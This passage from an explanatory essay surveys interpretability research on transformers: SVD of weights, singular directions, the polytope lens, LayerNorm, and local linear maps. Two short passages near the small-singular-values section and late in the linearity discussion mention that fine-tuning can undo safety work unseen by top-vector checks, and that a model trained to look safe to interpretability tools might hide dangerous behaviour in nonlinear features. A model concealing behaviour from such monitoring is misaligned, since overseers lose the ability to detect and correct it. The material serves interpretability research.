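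Nobody knows a real model's true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If singular vectors match features, a few terms of the sum should account for most of a head's attention to a token. They used the indirect object identification task, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the observed attention, and the number needed fell during training. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

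Their control is more informative than a random matrix. They randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the concentration disappeared. The concentration therefore depends on the vectors' directions, and a few large singular values can't explain it. The test covers only heads that earlier research had already tied to the task, and some of those showed no strong concentration. It also doesn't show what any of the vectors represent.

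### Which directions does a task need?

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) came closer to the mass deletion that a reader had proposed. They decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and gave every singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. In the OV and MLP weights, a masked direction takes the value it would have had on a similar prompt with a different answer, rather than being removed.

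They ran this on three tasks: indirect object identification, completing sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun, and predicting an end year later than a given start year.

| Task | Directions kept | Same answer as full model | Accuracy, masked / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Gendered pronoun | 3.2% | 86% | 75% / 77% |
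| Later year | 4.8% | 33% | not given |

For the pronoun task, a few directions reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The results for the year task are less convincing, but many different years are correct, so a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. The chosen directions generally worked much better than those with the largest singular values.

A direction can be easy to interpret but barely help the network tell masculine prompts from feminine ones. The strongest OV direction of head 7 in layer 11 has a singular value of 22 and promotes "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She". A labeller would surely call it the model's direction for female pronouns, but its mask was almost zero. Its average activation was 0.755 on masculine prompts and 0.774 on feminine ones. Multiplied by the singular value, both give a contribution of about 17 units, and they differ by only 0.4. The strongest direction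 of head 9 in layer 10 promotes similar words and had a mask of 1. Its singular value is only 9, but its contribution differs by about 8.5 units between masculine and feminine prompts.

The near-zero mask shows that head 7's direction doesn't help the model choose between "he" and "she" in these sentences. The direction may still have an effect, because the experiment replaced its value with an almost identical one and so didn't really remove it. It may constantly push the model towards feminine pronouns while other parts of the model offset that push.

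Ahmad and colleagues also tried to change the model's predictions. For all the gender directions they had identified, they replaced each activation with its average for the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. Without amplification, this turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". Doubling the change raised the figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five flipped every prediction in both directions. The amplified results are weak evidence about the model's own computation, because adding enough of any vector that promotes "he" to the final stream will eventually make the model predict "he".

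Millidge and Black saw no themes in the word lists for QK matrices, but Ahmad and colleagues looked at how the singular vectors score tokens in actual sentences. In head 6 of layer 9, one singular direction gives positive scores to names such as "Jerry" and "Susan" and negative scores to verbs such as "went" and "gave". Another direction picks out names, usually more strongly at their first mention, and a third responds mainly to the first token of the text. A vector can therefore have a recognisable function even if its word list is unreadable.

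The masks can only scale singular directions up or down, so the experiment would miss a useful direction that lies between several of them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and say the link between singular directions and causal subroutines still lacks formal justification.

The case is less developed for MLP layers. Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* splits the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into "detector-effector units". In each unit, a singular vector detects a pattern in the input and scales a second vector, which carries the output. The paper then measures each unit's direct contribution to a prediction.

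The method is faster than sparse autoencoders, but that doesn't show that singular vectors are the right units. Any full set of perpendicular input directions splits a matrix exactly, and one could compute contributions for any such set. The argument would be stronger if singular vectors were shown to concentrate the contributions in fewer units than randomly rotated vectors do, as Franco and colleagues showed for attention.

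### The smallest singular values

Millidge and Black focused on the top singular vectors because those are the directions a matrix stretches most. But the size of the output along a direction also depends on the input. A singular value of 10 and an input component of 0.1 give an output of 1, whereas a singular value of 0.5 and an input component of 8 give an output of 4. Franco and colleagues found that in Pythia, the largest contributions to attention often came from the smallest singular values.

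Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for signs of learning across the whole range of singular values. Random matrix theory predicts an interval for the singular values of a random matrix, so values outside it suggest that training has changed those directions. They compared this interval with the singular values of the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They also checked whether each singular vector lines up with a principal direction of variation in the layer's inputs.

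In one of BERT's MLP input matrices, some singular values were above the range expected for a random matrix and others were below it. The singular vectors at both ends overlapped with a principal direction of the inputs by more than 0.5, compared with about 0.1 by chance, while those in between overlapped much less. Both MLP matrices in Pythia showed the same pattern, and the alignment of their smallest singular vectors appeared mostly late in training.

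Removing the small singular values made the models' predictions worse, and much more so if the models had been fine-tuned first. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes many of its changes in this part of the weights. Companies use fine-tuning to make models safer, and other people can use it to undo that work. A check limited to the top 50 vectors could miss both kinds of change, which is a problem for Millidge and Black's suggestion that reading weights could serve as a first check for harmful behaviour.

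## Do polytopes describe a network better than directions do?

The singular vectors of an MLP layer's weights stay the same whatever text the model reads, but the set of active neurons changes from token to token. The polytope lens starts from these changes in which neurons are active.

### How ReLU neurons divide a space

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted input plus its bias is positive, and off otherwise. The inputs that make this sum zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The weights set the boundary's tilt, and the bias shifts it away from the origin. Several neurons cut the space into flat-sided cells called polytopes, and no neuron switches on or off within a cell.

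A layer with the two neurons ReLU($x_1 - 1$) and ReLU($x_2$) has its boundaries at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, which make four polytopes:

| Code | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | $x_1 < 1,\ x_2 < 0$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |
| 01 | $x_1 < 1,\ x_2 > 0$ | $(0,\ x_2)$ |
| 10 | $x_1 > 1,\ x_2 < 0$ | $(x_1 - 1,\ 0)$ |
| 11 | $x_1 > 1,\ x_2 > 0$ | $(x_1 - 1,\ x_2)$ |

The spline code in the left column has a 1 for each neuron that is on. The input (0.5, 1) lies in polytope 01 and maps to (0, 1). Scaling it by four gives (2, 4), which lies in polytope 11 and maps to (1, 4). Scaling the input therefore rotates the output by about 14 degrees. This could not happen with zero biases, because every boundary would pass through the origin and scaling a vector up would never move it across one.

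For a full MLP layer with ReLU neurons, the spline code can go into the formula as a diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and zeros:

$$\mathrm{mlp}(x) = W_{out}\, D\,(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

Within one polytope, $D$ is constant, so the layer applies a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Crossing one boundary flips one entry of $D$, which adds or removes a single neuron's contribution. That contribution is zero at the boundary itself, so the layer transforms inputs in neighbouring polytopes in almost the same way. Black and colleagues expect the same across several layers, as long as no neuron has unusually large weights.

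Much of this picture comes from Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, who in 2018 described networks as compositions of splines, which are functions made of simple pieces. ReLU($z$) is the larger of two such pieces, 0 and $z$. They later extended the theory to smooth activation functions by giving each neuron a probability of being on. For example, a GELU neuron with an input of 0.5 passes on about 69% of it.

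In a network with several layers, the spline code covers the neurons in every layer, and later layers' boundaries bend where they meet earlier ones. The number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and few inputs share a polytope. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counts the codes that 220,738 samples produce in the two ReLU layers of a small transformer. One layer has 67,313 codes, or about three samples per code, and the other has 145,834, or about one and a half. A single polytope is far too small to be a unit of meaning, which is why Black and colleagues proposed using groups of neighbouring polytopes.

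### What the experiments found

If these groups are the real features, a polysemantic direction should run through several of them, each with one meaning. To find such groups, Black and colleagues clustered activations from InceptionV1 and from the MLP layers of GPT-2-small with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They judged most clusters monosemantic. InceptionV1 had clusters for particular kinds of animal, and the later layers of GPT-2-small had clusters for strings of DNA and for specific emotional states.

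Clustering the spline codes also produced meaningful groups, with distance measured as the number of neurons on which two codes differ. Clusters in early layers grouped "http" with "https", and those in later layers grouped different terms for patients in medical trials. The codes don't record how strongly each neuron fires, but they preserve much of that information because each code confines the activation to a small region.

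One reader thought these results proved less than they seemed to. The clusters came from whole activation vectors (3,072 numbers per token in GPT-2-small), and a model would be expected to store similar inputs close together. The features-as-directions view also predicts this, because the same features at similar strengths add up to similar vectors. It would be more surprising, and would favour polytopes, if activations along a single polysemantic direction fell into separate groups, each with its own meaning. The paper itself notes that any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations should give monosemantic clusters.

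Another of the team's experiments came closer to that test, and its result favoured directions. Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2-small with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates activations as sums of non-negative parts. They then checked which spline-code clusters contained the activations closest to each direction. If a strong version of the polytope lens were right, even these directions should have crossed many polytope boundaries and changed meaning along the way. Instead they were largely monosemantic, as were the NMF directions in InceptionV1. The team concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all of a layer's polytopes. However, they showed only the activations with the highest cosine similarities, so the weaker matches could still have mixed meanings.

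The team also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Images of different classes tend to lie further apart, so the team counted the neurons that differed between two images and divided by the distance between their activations. In the trained InceptionV1, boundaries were slightly denser between classes. The difference was too consistent to be chance ($p \approx 4 \times 10^{-46}$) and grew towards the output. An untrained network didn't show it.

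This is good evidence that training puts boundaries in useful places. It is weaker evidence against directions, because one reason the paper gives for expecting the pattern is that superposition needs thresholds to silence interference, and someone who believes in feature directions would expect those thresholds too.

Black and colleagues' remaining prediction was that a classifier's answer would change where a scaled activation crossed a dense band of boundaries. They found a dense shell of boundaries around the origin, with its peak about halfway to the original activation. But scaling up took the activation into regions with fewer and fewer boundaries, and the predicted class often changed there anyway. They concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. Even that is doubtful, since the shell also appears along directions of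 random noise, which have no meaning.

The predicted class can change without the input crossing a polytope boundary, because inside one polytope each class score is a straight-line function of the scale $k$. Suppose the score for "cougar" is $3 + k$ and the score for "cheetah" is $1 + 2k$. At the original scale, $k = 1$, cougar scores 4 and cheetah scores 3. Above $k = 2$, cheetah scores higher, although no neuron has switched on or off.

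### Does LayerNorm rescue directions?

GPT-2, unlike InceptionV1, applies LayerNorm before each MLP layer. The post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* argues that this removes the scaling problem, because vectors that point in the same direction then land in the same polytope, whatever their length. All the MLP layer's inputs lie on a sphere (before the learned scale and shift), and the polytopes matter only where they intersect that sphere.

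The post uses "monosemantic" narrowly, to mean that all vectors in one direction go through the same affine map. Such a direction can still respond to several unrelated things, as many GPT-2 neurons do. A commenter also pointed out, and the post's author agreed, that the argument only covers a stream containing a single direction. A real stream is a sum of many features, and adding another feature can move the normalised vector into a different polytope.

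For example, suppose a network rescales each vector to length 1 instead of applying LayerNorm, and one neuron computes ReLU($x_1 - 0.8$). On its own, a feature along (1, 0) turns the neuron on at any strength, because the rescaled vector is always (1, 0). If a second feature of equal strength is present along (0, 1), the rescaled vector is (0.71, 0.71) and the neuron is off. If the first feature is three times as strong as the second, the rescaled vector is (0.95, 0.32) and the neuron is on. LayerNorm removes overall scale, but the features' relative strengths still affect which neurons fire.

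LayerNorm might favour directions for another reason. A reader of the polytope post pointed out that the rescaling factor depends on everything in the stream, so a model couldn't easily control which polytope a feature ends up in. That should push training towards features whose meaning doesn't depend on the polytope. One of the post's authors found this plausible and said the team hadn't thought much about LayerNorm.

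The commenter on the LayerNorm post wondered whether the influence of many other features might average out. The post's author suggested testing this by gradually rotating a normalised vector towards a chosen direction and seeing how smoothly the MLP output changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on whole models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the residual stream vectors after the first layer for two prompts, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and measured the change in the model's final vector.

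Between prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then settled again. It changed evenly between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions and the jumps as borders between them. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the borders grew sharper with training and model size.

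These regions seem to correspond to meaning, as the polytope lens predicts, but they are much larger than polytopes. Hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer alone changed sign along a path that appeared to cross one border between regions. Most polytope boundaries therefore make little difference to the output, and counting them is a poor way to find the few that do. The evidence on size is indirect, and Google's Gemma models were an exception to the pattern.

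### Can regions be combined?

Directions have the practical advantage that they can be added to a representation. One commenter gave the example of a photograph of a duck. If "sunny day" is a direction, adding it to the duck's representation gives a duck on a sunny day. A cluster of sunny-day pictures doesn't show how to make that change. Describing combinations of features can also take many more clusters than directions. Twenty features that are each present or absent need only twenty directions, but they can occur in more than a million combinations, each of which might need its own cluster.

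Black and colleagues conceded that their clusters amount to a dictionary in which only one entry can be active at a time, and that they had no way to break a region down into features that a person could understand separately. They wrote "we're not sure" about whether polytopes were worth the extra complexity. One of them suggested looking for directions among the spline codes, which would describe pathways through the network. But different pathways probably share neurons, so adding them up wouldn't always work.

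They still doubted that a complete list of feature directions would be enough. Each combination of features interferes in its own way, and predicting which neurons will fire may require calculating that interference. A reader replied that proponents of the directions view never claimed that networks are linear throughout. On their view, nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and explaining those steps is part of interpreting the network. Every ReLU network, even one with random weights, has polytopes, so the dispute is over which description makes the computation easier to understand.

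### How the two posts fit together

The reader who asked how the SVD post fitted the polytope lens argued that the post's linear assumption should fail, because the earlier work had suggested that an activation's size matters as well as its direction, and weights determine activations. The author who replied conceded that the SVD work "doesn't really fit in with that framework". The writer of another reply, evidently Black, called linear features "low hanging fruit" and warned that understanding all of them would probably not fully explain a network's behaviour.

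The conflict is smaller than the exchange suggests. In the MLP formula above, the spline code changes $D$ but not $W_{in}$ or $W_{out}$, so the singular vectors of $W_{in}$ still describe what the layer can read, and those of $W_{out}$ still describe what it can write. The mapping from what the layer reads to what it writes varies between polytopes, and the SVD of either matrix alone can't reveal that mapping. This problem doesn't arise for an attention head's OV matrix, which has no neurons in the middle.

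In the 2023 essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge favors directions but labels the essay "pretty speculative". The evidence is circumstantial. Moving along a line inside an image generator can add sunglasses to a face. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from a model's activations, and deleting a few directions can often remove a concept. Millidge also points out that averaging the weights of different models can produce a working model. This is weaker evidence, because weights that average well don't show that features add up in the activations.

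Some commenters took the title literally and proposed testing whether a network's output for the sum of two inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each. Millidge replied that it clearly does not, and that the claim is about the features inside the network. On this account, one nonlinear function maps the input to a space where features add, and another maps that space to the output. Polytopes could describe those two functions, while directions describe the space between them.

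A commenter offered an argument for why superposition would favour linear features. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and overlapping features add interference $e$. A linear reading gives $a + e$, so the error is $e$ whatever the feature's strength. A quadratic reading gives

$$(a + e)^2 = a^2 + 2ae + e^2,$$

and the error now grows with $a$. With many features present at once, linear readings are more robust.

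Some of the evidence against directions comes from research on erasing concepts from a model's representations. One reader noted that after researchers remove everything one nonlinear method can detect about a concept, another can still recover some of it. Millidge accepted that some features must be nonlinear and gave an "uncalibrated" guess that representations are about 90% linear. The essay also describes a worst case, in which people find linear features everywhere because those are the only ones they can recognise. Training a model to look safe to interpretability tools might then push dangerous behaviour into the nonlinear part.

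### Later work on local descriptions

If a direction's meaning depends on the input, we can compute a new linear map for every input and take its SVD. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and several other open models. The method runs the model on a text, then freezes every nonlinear factor at the value it took. For example, the Swish activation function multiplies $z$ by sigmoid($z$), which is about 0.88 at $z = 2$, so the frozen function multiplies its input by 0.88. Once the attention weights and normalisation factors are also frozen, there is one matrix per input token, and the sum of the matrices' outputs reproduces the model's final vector almost exactly.

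For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest singular vectors of these matrices decode to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", along with likely next words such as "only". A few vectors account for most of each map. This resembles the SVD post's result, but these matrices reflect which neurons were active.

The exact match is limited evidence, because for any input vector $x$ and output vector $y$, the matrix $y x^{\top} / (x \cdot x)$ sends $x$ to $y$, regardless of what the network does in between. The words and the effects of interventions are better evidence. In a pilot test, Golden computed the maps for "The Golden Gate" and mixed their output into a middle layer while the model continued "Here is a painting of the". The model then described the Golden Gate Bridge.

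The frozen maps aren't polytopes either. A single map applies to every input in a polytope, but a frozen map is correct at only one point. At $z = 2$ the true slope of Swish is about 1.09, so the frozen value of 0.88 gives the correct output but wrongly predicts how the output changes as $z$ changes. The later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, therefore calls transformers "pointwise" linear and states that they are not piecewise linear, which means that, strictly speaking, these models have no polytopes.

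Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit regions to the activations themselves. Their model describes an activation as

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions that apply only there, and $z$ says how far to move along each. They trained it on 100 million activations at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 regions. One region in Llama collects uses of the word "National". Its centre promotes words such as "Museum" and "Institute", one local direction promotes sports leagues, and another promotes committees and Congress. This goes some way towards solving the problem of combination, because the region gives the general subject and the directions fill in the details.

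In one task, researchers try to find and change the part of a model's activations that determines its answer to a multiple-choice question. In Gemma, the regions scored 80% and sparse autoencoders 65%. Using only the regions' centres lowered the score to 39%, so much of it depended on the local directions. In Llama, the regions scored 71% and ordinary principal directions 74%. The best supervised method scored about 92% in both models. Moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered a model's text towards a concept better than adding an autoencoder's direction did, but a plain written instruction worked better than either.

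Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of their decomposition by size, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. This comparison is less fair because each method had a different test of interpretability, and the region method had only two parts per activation to label.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, object that such regions are only clusters in the data and lack an exact geometric structure. The method doesn't require the regions' edges to match the places where neurons switch. So the results support the idea that directions can be local, but don't show that polytope boundaries are the way to find where each direction applies.
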